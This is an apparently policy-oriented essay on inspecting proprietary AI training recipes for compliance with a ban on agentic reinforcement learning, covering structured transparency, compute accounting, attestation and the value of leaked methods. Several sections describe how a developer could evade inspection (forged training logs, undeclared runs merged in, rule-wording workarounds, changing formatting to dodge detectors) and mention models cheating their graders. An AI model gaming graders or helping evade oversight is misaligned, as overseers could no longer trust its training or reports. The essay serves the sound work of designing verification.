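# Protecting proprietary training recipes during compliance inspection

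## What a training recipe is and why inspecting one is difficult

A training recipe is the full set of choices that produce an AI model: its architecture, the data mix and filters, the sequence of training stages, the reward design, the numerical settings and the code. Developers, meaning the companies or state bodies that train models, mostly keep their recipes secret, because a competitor who obtained one could skip much of the costly trial and error behind it. A law, contract or treaty may still require a developer to show how it trained a model. The developer then submits a declaration describing the training, and an inspector checks it. The inspector may be a regulator, an auditor, an independent evaluator or a team from another state.

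Inspection is difficult because the evidence for the declaration is the recipe itself. Suppose a rule permits AI systems built as tools, which answer a request and stop, and forbids training a model to act on its own over many steps. To prove compliance, the developer has to show inspectors the training stages that could have taught the model to act that way, which are among the stages it least wants outsiders to see. Its government may also want to keep some of the methods secret.

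### The parts of a recipe

Few developers of large models have published a whole recipe. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence did so in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents six language models together with their data, code, training logs and 380 checkpoints (saved copies of a model partway through training). The team says that even developers who let anyone download their models rarely release the data and decisions behind them. The documentation for the team's largest model, which has about 375 billion parameters, gives a fair idea of what a closed developer has on file.

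Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. A rival would want the proportions of that mix. The K2 Team chose them by predicting how each candidate mix would score at full scale, instead of trusting small trial runs, and the predictions favored a mix heavy in web text. A competitor who learned that finding, which fits in one sentence, would not have to pay for the experiments behind it. The rule for setting the learning rate (how far each update moves the model's weights) at different model sizes would save a competitor similar work, as would the pipelines that wrote the roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text in the pretraining data. The team says open releases disclose such pipelines less often than any other part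 of model development.

A middle stage follows, which trains on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data. It extends the length of text the model can handle from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. It also includes agent trajectories, which are records of a model working through a task with tools.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations of good answers. Both the demonstrations and the knowledge of what ruins them are valuable. The K2 Team's early runs produced a model that often invented tool calls, and the team traced the fault to training examples that used undeclared tools or got tool names wrong. Every example now has to pass an automatic check. A competitor could study the finished model for a long time without learning about the faulty examples or the check.

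In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The recipe consists of the tasks, the environments in which the model attempts them, the verifiers that score the attempts, and the settings. For its expert model in tool use, the K2 Team ran 128 attempts at each of 16 tasks per update. It subtracted up to 0.3 from the reward when an attempt included faulty tool calls, but only if the attempt had otherwise succeeded. For knowledge work, it applied the penalty to every attempt. The main settings for all five experts fit in a table of about a dozen rows, which an attentive visitor could memorise.

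The K2 Team built its flagship model by training five experts with reinforcement learning, merging them into one model and fine-tuning the result. This reverses the order in textbook accounts, which usually put supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. An inspector therefore can't assume that a given kind of training will appear at a particular place in the records.

### Agentic reinforcement learning

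Developers have long used reinforcement learning to make single answers more helpful or accurate. Agentic reinforcement learning instead rewards a model for the outcome of a multi-step task in which it uses tools or acts in an environment. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) formally set out the difference in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than five hundred works.

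| | Training on single responses | Agentic reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an episode | One response | Many steps |
| What the model can do | Write text | Write text, call tools, change the environment |
| What the model sees | The whole prompt | A partial view of a changing environment |
| What earns reward | The response | Finishing the task, sometimes also progress along the way |
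| Quantity to maximise | E[r(a)] | E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] |

In the left-hand formula, r(a) is the score of a single response a, and training raises its expected value. In the right-hand formula, R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The sum runs over all the steps of the task, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum matters for a rule about tools because it makes a step that earns nothing now worth taking if it leads to a reward ten steps later, so training favours a model that plans.

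The difference between supervised fine-tuning and agentic reinforcement learning also matters to an inspector. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, describes fine-tuning as imitating trajectories that another model produced, whereas agentic reinforcement learning lets a model learn from situations its own actions created.

An inspector enforcing a rule that allows only tools, not agents, would look for reinforcement learning because it is the most direct way to turn a language model into an agent. Zhang and colleagues call it the critical mechanism for that change. Such a rule also has a safety argument behind it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) observe that regulators might restrict particular training techniques as unsafe, and they cite the argument by Michael Cohen and colleagues (*Science*, 2024) that long-term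 planning agents may be inherently dangerous.

A model can pick up a good deal of agent-like behaviour without agentic reinforcement learning. The middle stage of the K2 Team's training drew on sources with 13.8 million examples that involve tools, and the model learned from them by ordinary next-token prediction. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to decide whether it covers this kind of imitation too.

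An inspector could test the finished model instead of examining the recipe, but behavioural tests are better evidence of what a model can do than of how it learned to do it. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) reports an experiment on a related question, whether tests could detect that a developer had broken the rules by using private documents in reinforcement learning. For each of two datasets, the researchers trained 100 models, half of them in breach. When set to wrongly flag at most 10 per cent of the compliant models, the test caught 67 per cent of the violators on one dataset and 60 per cent on the other. It also used triggers built to provoke a telltale response. An inspector looking for agentic training in general would probably have no such triggers, and so would need the training records.

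### Thin inspections and thorough ones

The least demanding way to inspect training records is a spot check. In a scheme called proof-of-learning, the developer logs checkpoints and the data it used between them, and the inspector re-runs a few stretches of training to see whether the results match. *SciCheck* (2026), which adapts the idea to scientific work, notes that later researchers found ways to construct logs that pass the check using less computation than honest training. A developer could therefore use a false log to hide how it trained its model.

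A developer may not need to forge records, because genuine ones can be incomplete. The reinforcement learning for the K2 Team's flagship model took 4.7 days. The team points out that separate groups can train the experts on separate clusters, and merging them took a few minutes. A dishonest developer could train one expert at an undeclared site, merge it in, and show the inspector accurate records of everything else. The inspector would then lack completeness, the assurance that the records cover all the training that took place.

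Harack and colleagues treat this as a general problem of proving a negative. A developer can show that a capability exists by using it, but showing that no hidden team or run exists takes a lot of evidence of different kinds. They describe three partial answers from existing practice: tying the inspection to specific declarations, searching separately for omissions, and accounting for a finite input such as computing power, so that little remains for undeclared work.

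All of that pushes the inspector to ask for more, and thorough inspection of reinforcement learning requires detailed access. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes how one team audited its own training for signs that the model was cheating its graders. Every one to three days, the team reviewed between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions across 147 environments. The auditors extracted every tool result, error and reward. For the three best sessions in each environment, they also rebuilt the work the model had submitted and checked what that work actually did. Outsiders who did the same would learn the tasks, the graders and the graders' weak points, which are close to the most useful part of the recipe for a competitor.

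### The transparency-security trade-off

Arms control negotiators faced this problem long before AI developers did. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage. For example, inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

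They put the argument into a model with two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches it. Without inspectors on the ground, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and S is the total value the two states gain by keeping the deal. G is what the cheater gains from being newly armed, compared with its position if the deal collapses, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the value at stake multiplied by the chance that cheating is detected, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. Inspections raise τ, which increases the left side. But in the same model, they can also improve the watcher's prospects in a conflict and worsen the other side's, to the point where the watcher gains more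 by breaking the deal and exploiting what it has learned. For some pairs of states, no degree of openness both deters cheating and keeps the watcher in the deal, so no deal is possible.

The historical cases support the same conclusion as the algebra, though less neatly. On Coe and Vaynman's account, Iraq had nothing to hide after the Gulf War. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because its leaders expected the United States to use the information to overthrow them. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement of the period covered only the building of large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

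Training recipes mostly can't be checked from outside. Satellite images show roughly how big a data centre is, but Harack and colleagues note that the same chips can run very different computations, so an outsider can't tell which ones took place. They estimate that states could not verify compliance with rules about data-centre computations today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They say the severity of the trade-off between inspection and secrecy depends on how sensitive the information is, how much of what an inspection reveals is irrelevant to the agreement, and how much the other side could find out anyway.

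The second of those factors is a problem for recipes. Inspectors can measure a shrouded missile from outside to confirm that it is there, without learning the secrets of its design. With a recipe, the reward code that shows whether training was agentic may itself be what the developer wants to protect. Biology offers a closer parallel. According to Harack and colleagues, one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system is that inspectors would have had to gather information on civilian biotechnology, possibly including trade secrets.

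How much a leak matters also depends on who is inspecting. A regulator inspecting a company does not sell models, so the company's fear is that its recipe will reach a competitor through a careless file transfer, a disclosed document or an inspector's next job. Both sides answer to the same courts, which can punish false declarations and leaks. When a state inspects a rival state, the inspectors work for the competitor. The inspected state has to assume that they will report whatever they see, and no court has authority over both states. Confidentiality agreements can therefore give a company substantial protection from leaks by a regulator, but they offer very little between rival states, where protection has to come mostly from limiting what the inspectors can see.

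Harack and colleagues focus more on states than on companies, but they expect that methods good enough to reassure militaries and intelligence agencies would usually protect commercial secrets as well. Methods that protect commercial secrets are much less likely to reassure militaries and intelligence agencies. Politics can also change what rivals will accept. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty over a change of leadership or social unrest sometimes leads adversaries to accept intensive verification.

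### Where inspection stands in December 2026

The most prominent US commitment to outside checks is voluntary. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirement.

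The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), and a company that misses the dates faces no penalty (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The accord also names no auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the companies, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and so has an interest in the answer.

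An auditor who does everything the accord provides for might still never open a recipe, because the job is to judge whether a company's controls work. A company could pass without anyone comparing its training records with a declaration. According to Newsday, an executive order from June 2026 lets the federal government vet advanced systems for up to a month before release, again only if the developer agrees, and the vetting covers the system's national security risk, not how the developer trained it. Anthropic came somewhat closer to recipe inspection in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures (Ough, 2026, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*).

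Some state laws will require audits, but no regime yet inspects training recipes for agentic reinforcement learning. Anyone designing such an inspection has to borrow from inspections of other things, such as missiles, or rely on methods that are still proposals. The purpose-built techniques are new. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes certifying a training run by taking quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour and occasionally making the trainer replay a stretch of the run. Liu and Sharma tested the method on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and the K2 Team's flagship is nearly 200 times the size of the largest of those.

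## Deciding what the inspector has to learn

A rule that permits tools and forbids agents is too vague to inspect. Someone has to turn it into statements about training that are either true or false, then work out the least evidence that would settle each one. If the two sides negotiate access first, they will argue about how much of the recipe to open before they have agreed what the inspector is looking for. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is similarly vague. It asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They propose three levels of access, from querying the model with minimal background information to full access to its internals. These levels suit a search for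 dangerous capabilities, where the evaluator can't know beforehand what will turn up. An inspector checking a declaration has a narrower question and can usually ask for less access.

### From a rule to four claims

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verification of a rule on large-scale AI into two jobs. The first is to show that the declared computing complied, meaning that the models came from the training the developer describes and that the data and code have the required properties. The second is to show that there was no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres.

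The same division works for a single company. Take an invented developer, Ashdown, which sells a model that reads contracts, invoices and court filings and answers questions about them. The law permits the model as a tool and forbids agentic reinforcement learning. Ashdown declares three stages of training: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning in which the model gives one response to each task and a grader scores it. It makes four claims to the regulator:

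1. The training record lists every large training job.
2. No job used multi-step tool-use episodes.
3. Every rewarded episode was one response, with no outside action.
4. The deployed weights came from this run.

Ashdown wants to protect its architecture, its data mix, the code that filters the data, its reward design and its settings.

Claims 2 and 3 cover the rule's main requirements, but they do little to establish compliance unless claims 1 and 4 are also true. If claim 1 is false, Ashdown could have left its agentic training out of the record. If claim 4 is false, it could show the regulator a compliant training run and sell a different model.

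Several terms in the claims need definitions. A language model writes its response one token at a time, so every response could be called a multi-step episode. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts a complete command as one action, because the environment executes a command only when the model has finished writing it. In the guide's example of a text adventure game, "go south" is one action however many tokens it takes, and the game's reply is an observation. The rest of the definition comes from the contrast that Zhang and colleagues draw between single responses and agentic training. Claim 3 then means that every rewarded episode has a horizon of T = 1 and no outside actions. The horizon is the number of steps, and an outside action is a tool call or a change to an environment. An inspector can check this against a log without deciding whether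 the model is "agentic".

The rule needs a numerical threshold for "large". Baker and colleagues use the term for thousands of AI chips running for several months, which fits pretraining. But the K2 Team's reinforcement learning took less than five days, so a threshold based on pretraining could exempt reinforcement learning, the stage the rule is about. Ashdown's regulator should set a much lower threshold for jobs that use rewards. Claim 4 also helps, because a complete history of the deployed weights would include even a small job that altered them.

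### Structured transparency

Once the claims are fixed, the regulator has to check them without learning everything else. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structured transparency" for arranging an information flow so that it serves an agreed purpose and no other. The parties settle in advance who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it, and the system enforces those terms. In a secret ballot, for example, everyone learns the count without learning how a neighbour voted. The paper divides structured transparency into five components.

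Input privacy lets someone process information without seeing it. Ashdown could run the regulator's program over its reward code on a protected machine that returns only the program's answer, so no official reads the code.

Output privacy prevents the recipient from inferring the secret from the answer. If the program returned the number of training tokens from each source, the regulator would learn Ashdown's data mix without opening a file. A yes-or-no answer about whether any source contained tool logs reveals far less, although a long series of such answers can together reveal a secret.

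Input verification establishes where the information came from. The regulator needs to know that Ashdown's logs come from the training cluster and that nobody fabricated them. It would help if the cluster digitally signed each log entry during training.

Output verification establishes that the processing was correct. Suppose a program counts the steps in each training episode and reports a maximum of one. The regulator then needs evidence that the agreed program ran, unaltered, on all the logs it was supposed to cover.

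Flow governance determines who can change the arrangement. Ashdown and the regulator might each hold a key, with both keys needed to run a new query. Without a control like this, someone could later use a program approved for counting steps to extract reward functions.

These components often conflict because the simplest way to trust a log is to read it. Trask and colleagues attribute this difficulty to three problems.

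The copy problem is that whoever receives information can use it again. Once the regulator has a copy of Ashdown's filter code, only the law and the regulator's good behaviour keep the code from spreading.

The bundling problem is that the fact an inspector needs usually comes attached to facts the inspector doesn't need. Trask and colleagues use the example of a driver's licence, which shows a bartender the holder's address as well as their age. Cutting out the date of birth doesn't help, because nobody would believe the scrap. Training logs have the same problem. The entry proving that an episode had one response also contains the task, the response and the score, which together reveal a good deal about the reward design. If Ashdown blacks out everything except "steps: 1", the regulator again has to take Ashdown's word that the episode had one response.

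The recursive oversight problem arises when the two sides have a trusted third-party auditor read everything and report only the verdict. The auditor then knows Ashdown's whole recipe, and perhaps several competitors' recipes too, so somebody has to oversee the auditor. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

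*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds the edit problem, in which a recipient can't tell whether the holder altered a record before sending it. For a declaration, this may be the worst of the four problems, because Ashdown keeps the logs and would have a motive to change them. A cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes the data without revealing it, exposes later edits but not entries that were false when Ashdown made them.

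Trask and colleagues think newer cryptographic tools can do much of the unbundling, and small pilots with secure enclaves have begun to test this. They accept that no tool can truly solve the copy problem, so secrets are still safest when the regulator doesn't need to ask for them.

### The least evidence for each claim

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Secret exposed | A way to expose less |
|---|---|---|---|
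| 1. The record lists every large job | A register of jobs and their chip-hours, checked against what all the chips could have done | Size and timing of each job, which hint at architecture and settings | Give the regulator totals and the unexplained remainder; commit to the details and open a few at random |
| 2. No job used multi-step tool-use episodes | The code each job ran, and a count of steps and tool calls | Training code, data mix, reward design | Run an agreed scanning program over the full records and release only the counts |
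| 3. Every rewarded episode was one response with no outside action | Reward logs showing where episodes begin and end, and records of the cluster's connections to other systems | Tasks and reward design | Scan the structure of every episode; let an inspector read only a small random sample in full |
| 4. The deployed weights came from this run | An unbroken chain of fingerprints from the starting weights to the deployed ones, with some stretches re-run | Architecture, settings, and the data in the stretches re-run | Keep the re-runs on a protected machine and release only whether the fingerprints match |

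The evidence for claim 1 comes from compute accounting (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*), which aims to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose Ashdown has 4,000 chips for 100 days, or 9.6 million chip-hours, and the inspector can confirm jobs that used 9.3 million. The remaining 300,000 are too few if the smallest training run worth worrying about takes a million chip-hours, but more than enough if it takes 50,000. Idle time and crashed jobs make the figure less certain. The calculation covers only the chips the regulator knows about, so a separate search for rented or hidden ones is needed.

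For claim 4, the regulator has to tie the paperwork to a particular model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed records of the datasets, code, software versions, settings, hardware and running times, bound to a digest of the exact model file. The settings and hardware details appear only as hashes, so a reader can detect a later change without learning the values. Binding stops Ashdown from attaching good paperwork to another model, but the paperwork could still be false. Liu and Sharma's scheme checks the training itself by replaying parts of the run. It can detect that a developer used undeclared data without revealing the data, and it slowed a run on their 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19 per cent. However, their verifier starts with the model's full initial state, including weights whose dimensions would show much of Ashdown's architecture.

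Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators miss more problems when they have less information, and the same probably holds for inspectors checking training records. The agreement should therefore specify what happens when a narrow check finds something odd. If the scan finds 40 episodes with two responses each, the regulator needs the right to open those 40, and Ashdown needs to know that the regulator can't open any others.

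### Keeping the wording and breaking the purpose

Ashdown could truthfully prove all four claims and still sell an agent. Baker and colleagues warn that a verified technical rule may not address the concern behind it, but leave the choice of rules to other work. Trask and colleagues likewise discuss how to enforce an information flow without settling which flows are worth having. Ordinary research has already produced several ways around the wording of a ban on agentic reinforcement learning.

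One is to cut a long task into single steps. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning*, started from an expert's record of a whole task. At each point in the record they asked the model for the next action, and rewarded it if the action matched the expert's. Every training episode had a horizon of 1. The chance of finishing the whole task in the fewest possible steps then obeys

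Pₜ(sₜ) = E[r(sₜ, a) · Pₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁)]

where r is 1 if action a matches the expert's choice in state sₜ and 0 otherwise. The chances multiply along the task, so small improvements at each step compound. A model that matches the expert 95 per cent of the time at every step completes 30 steps without a slip about 21 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it does so about 74 per cent of the time. Hu and colleagues prove that better single steps raise the chance of success over the whole task, on the assumption that the improvement carries over to situations outside the expert's record. Their model of 1.5 billion parameters succeeded on 70 per cent of planning tasks that took more than 30 steps, and it beat models of up to 14 billion parameters. The training log would pass claim 3 as written.

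Another way is to have the model simulate the outside world. In *EnvACE*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a tool call, then write the reply the tool might have given, and continue for up to 30 turns. A reward for finishing the task shapes both roles. No tool runs, and since the model writes every word, a developer could log the whole exchange as one long response. The average score of their 8-billion-parameter model on three sets of agent tests rose from 28.5 to 32.9. The training used 16 chips, too few to reach any threshold designed for pretraining. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a separate model to simulate the world. Search agents trained entirely on its fictional facts and documents improved at real searches.

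A developer can also train without rewards. The fine-tuning in *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) teaches a model to imitate expert records of multi-step tool use. The records already include the tools' replies, so no tool runs during training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses such records earlier, in pretraining, including some from the team's own reinforcement learning runs. An earlier version without tool-use data did much worse than a rival model on most agent tests, and adding the data closed much of the gap. Ashdown could buy records like these from a supplier that had done the forbidden training. Its own job register would still be accurate, and the history of its weights would show no forbidden training.

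The ban still has some value, because the substitutes seem to lack some of the benefits of multi-step training. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) attributes its gains mainly to carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, and less to choosing better individual actions. Single-response training can make recovery worse. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025), models trained that way solved problems well but tended to repeat a wrong answer when told to try again. A developer that keeps to the ban's wording probably gets a weaker agent for now, but Hu and colleagues' 70 per cent is high enough that a regulator shouldn't rely on the agent being weaker.

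The regulator can keep the four claims if it tightens the definitions they rely on. An "episode" should include a single step taken from a longer task. An "outside action" should include a tool call that a simulator, or the model itself, answers. The record of training jobs should give the origin of any tool-use data, including data the developer bought. Before finalizing the text, the regulator could also pay a few engineers to design an agent that satisfies it.

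Each of these repairs requires Ashdown to reveal more of its recipe. To show that its prompts aren't steps from longer tasks, it has to let a person or program examine them, and tracing tool-use data exposes part of the data mix. Broad definitions can also catch innocent developers, since ordinary web text and code contain many tool logs. The regulator should decide before the inspection how much imitation it will tolerate, while nobody knows which answer would suit Ashdown.

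### The inspector's secrets

So far only Ashdown has had anything to hide. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need privacy as well, and that most proposals neglect it. Write P for what a party wants to keep private and R for what it requires from the other side, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when both of these hold:

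P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The regulator needs evidence from Ashdown's reward logs. Ashdown needs assurance that the inspectors are staying within the agreed limits and handling its material safely. Letting Ashdown watch the inspectors work could provide that assurance, but it would also reveal which records they choose and what they look for.

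Bucknall and colleagues illustrate the danger with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to recognise the official test, and it weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer would find cheating easier, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system under test. If Ashdown learned that the regulator's program finds tool calls by their formatting, it could change the formatting.

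Existing arrangements mostly favour the developer. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a workflow in which a researcher proposes a question, the model's owner approves it, and the researcher receives only the answer. This protects the owner well, but it also lets the owner see every question in advance and veto it. Beers and Toner suggest legislation to override refusals.

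A serious drawback of secret tests is that the developer can't easily contest the result. Suppose the regulator announces that one of Ashdown's jobs contained multi-step episodes and won't explain how it reached that conclusion. The flagged entries might be retries after a crash, or customer conversations that look like tool use. Ashdown could clear up either mistake in an afternoon if it could see the entries and the test. Such mistakes are likely, since even the behavioural test for misuse of private documents allows for some false alarms.

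Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections that bear on appeals, though they don't discuss appeals directly. One is that outsiders should be able to judge the quality of an evaluation. The other is that cooperation makes evaluations better. They quote Anthropic, which said after an outside audit that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. They answer that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators, and that more sensitive tests could be kept more secret. Ashdown would know from accreditation that its inspector is generally competent, but that wouldn't help it show that this particular finding is wrong.

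Much of the conflict goes away if the secrecy has an end date. The definitions and the standard for passing can be public from the start. Ashdown commits to its records, and the regulator commits to its test program and its method of choosing samples, before either side sees what the other has. If the regulator then makes an adverse finding, it shows Ashdown the flagged entries and the test behind them, and Ashdown can check that the regulator didn't change the test after seeing the records. The regulator loses nothing by revealing its choice of samples at that point, because Ashdown can no longer alter the records it committed to. But if the regulator reveals a detection program, the next developer may learn to evade it. The regulator might therefore show the details of its best programs only to a neutral expert whom both sides accept. Bucknall and colleagues suggest such an intermediary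 but warn that developers may resist giving up control and that the intermediary must be trustworthy.

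## Judging which parts of a recipe are worth protecting

Every safeguard costs money or makes the inspection less thorough, so Ashdown and its regulator need to know which secrets deserve one. Ashdown will probably call all of them vital if it decides alone. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the severity of seven security risks for each of six kinds of access that an outside evaluator might have. Ashdown needs a finer division, because its list of training stages and its filter code might sit in the same folder even though a competitor would pay a lot for one and almost nothing for the other.

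### What a leak saves a competitor

Suppose a training run costs C, and a secret method achieves the same result with 1/m of the computing power. A competitor that learns the method pays C/m and saves

C − C/m = C(1 − 1/m)

For a $400 million run, the saving is $80 million with m = 1.25, $200 million with m = 2, and $360 million with m = 10.

C is the competitor's budget, which may be very different from Ashdown's. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, Ashdown's 9.6 million chip-hours cost $24 million, so a firm repeating the run with a method worth m = 1.25 would save less than $5 million. A large laboratory could save $80 million with the same method, if the method still works at that scale.

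Combining methods saves less than the sum of their separate savings. Two methods worth 1.25 each give m = 1.56 at best, which saves $144 million instead of $160 million, and real methods tend to overlap, which reduces the savings further. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without a series of well-known improvements. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older design, but the improvements together produced a 7.9-fold gain. A competitor that already has good methods therefore gains less from one more.

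The value also falls with time, because the competitor might have found the method anyway. Suppose the chance that it still lacks the method halves every h months. A leak today then saves, on average,

C(1 − 1/m) · 2^(−t/h)

on a run that starts t months from now. For the $400 million run and m = 1.25:

| Chance of still lacking the method halves every | Run starts at once | Run starts in 6 months | Run starts in 12 months |
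|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $80 million | $28 million | $10 million |
| 12 months | $80 million | $57 million | $40 million |
| 24 months | $80 million | $67 million | $57 million |

This gives the regulator an easy way to protect sensitive records. Ashdown can commit to all its records now and open the most sensitive ones six months later, when a leak would do less harm. The regulator has to wait until then for a verdict on anything those records are needed to prove.

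Failed experiments require a different calculation because they have no m. Knowing about a failure saves a competitor the cost of trying the same thing. If Ashdown ran 40 trials at $500,000 each and 34 failed, a competitor that would have tried half of the failures saves $8.5 million by reading a list of them.

All of this measures what the competitor gains. Ashdown could lose more than that if the competitor uses the method to sell a better contract reader to Ashdown's customers, or nothing if the competitor works in another market.

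### Evidence that recipes matter

Each year, better methods have reduced the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability, but estimates of the reduction vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study estimating that training efficiency improves roughly 2- to 6-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) identifies models that matched earlier ones with less computing power. It estimates yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but describes its method as quite unreliable.

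These figures combine widely known methods with methods that one company keeps secret, and only the secret ones can leak. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. For 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they estimated how much of each model's score on a broad knowledge test came from computing power, industry-wide progress, and something particular to the developer. The developer accounted for 14 to 18 per cent of the differences. Among the best models, computing power accounted for 80 to 90 per cent, since the top model's training compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period.

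Secret methods mattered much more below the frontier. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used its computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, and that Microsoft used its own about 60 times as efficiently. Ashdown sells a specialised product and probably competes in this part of the market, so its recipe may be worth more, relative to its computing budget, than a frontier laboratory's.

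I would not put much weight on any single company's figure.

The company effect covers everything a developer does well, including things an inspector couldn't take, such as hiring good engineers. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the standard errors are nearly as large as the estimates. The study also leaves out reasoning models, so it provides little evidence about the value of reinforcement learning methods.

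Developers' secrecy is another sign that recipes matter. OpenAI published the size and data mix of GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld both for GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of size and training data for large closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that even among sixteen notable open releases, none included the full data recipe. Competition may not be the only reason, because disclosing training data also exposes a company to copyright lawsuits.

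Companies also sue over this knowledge. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI over confidential information that it said departing employees had taken there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the suit in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her order, in which she found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself. The amended version concerned a presentation that an xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training (the stages after pretraining) and wanted what Li knew. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Lin dismissed that version for good on 15 June because asking candidates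 about past work is routine and xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential.

xAI did better against Li himself. According to the law firm Beck Reed Riden, the court in that case issued a temporary restraining order after finding that xAI's trade-secret claim was likely to succeed. The two cases together suggest that a court will protect a recipe from the person who takes it more readily than from the company that might benefit. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points to a further difficulty: even if the suit against OpenAI had gone ahead, xAI would have had to show that a particular stolen file or method shaped something inside OpenAI's models. Ashdown would face the same difficulty if its reward code reached a competitor through an inspector.

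Lawsuits are imperfect evidence of value, since a company may sue partly to discourage its staff from leaving. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attributes the growth in trade secret suits to fierce competition for engineers and the scarcity of other legal protection for AI technology. Some suits have nothing to do with training. Apple and OpenAI, for example, are suing each other over devices and suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026).

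Pay is similarly ambiguous. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Some of that money would pay for their knowledge of OpenAI's methods, and some for their ability to invent new ones, which can't be leaked in a file.

### Evidence that competitors catch up anyway

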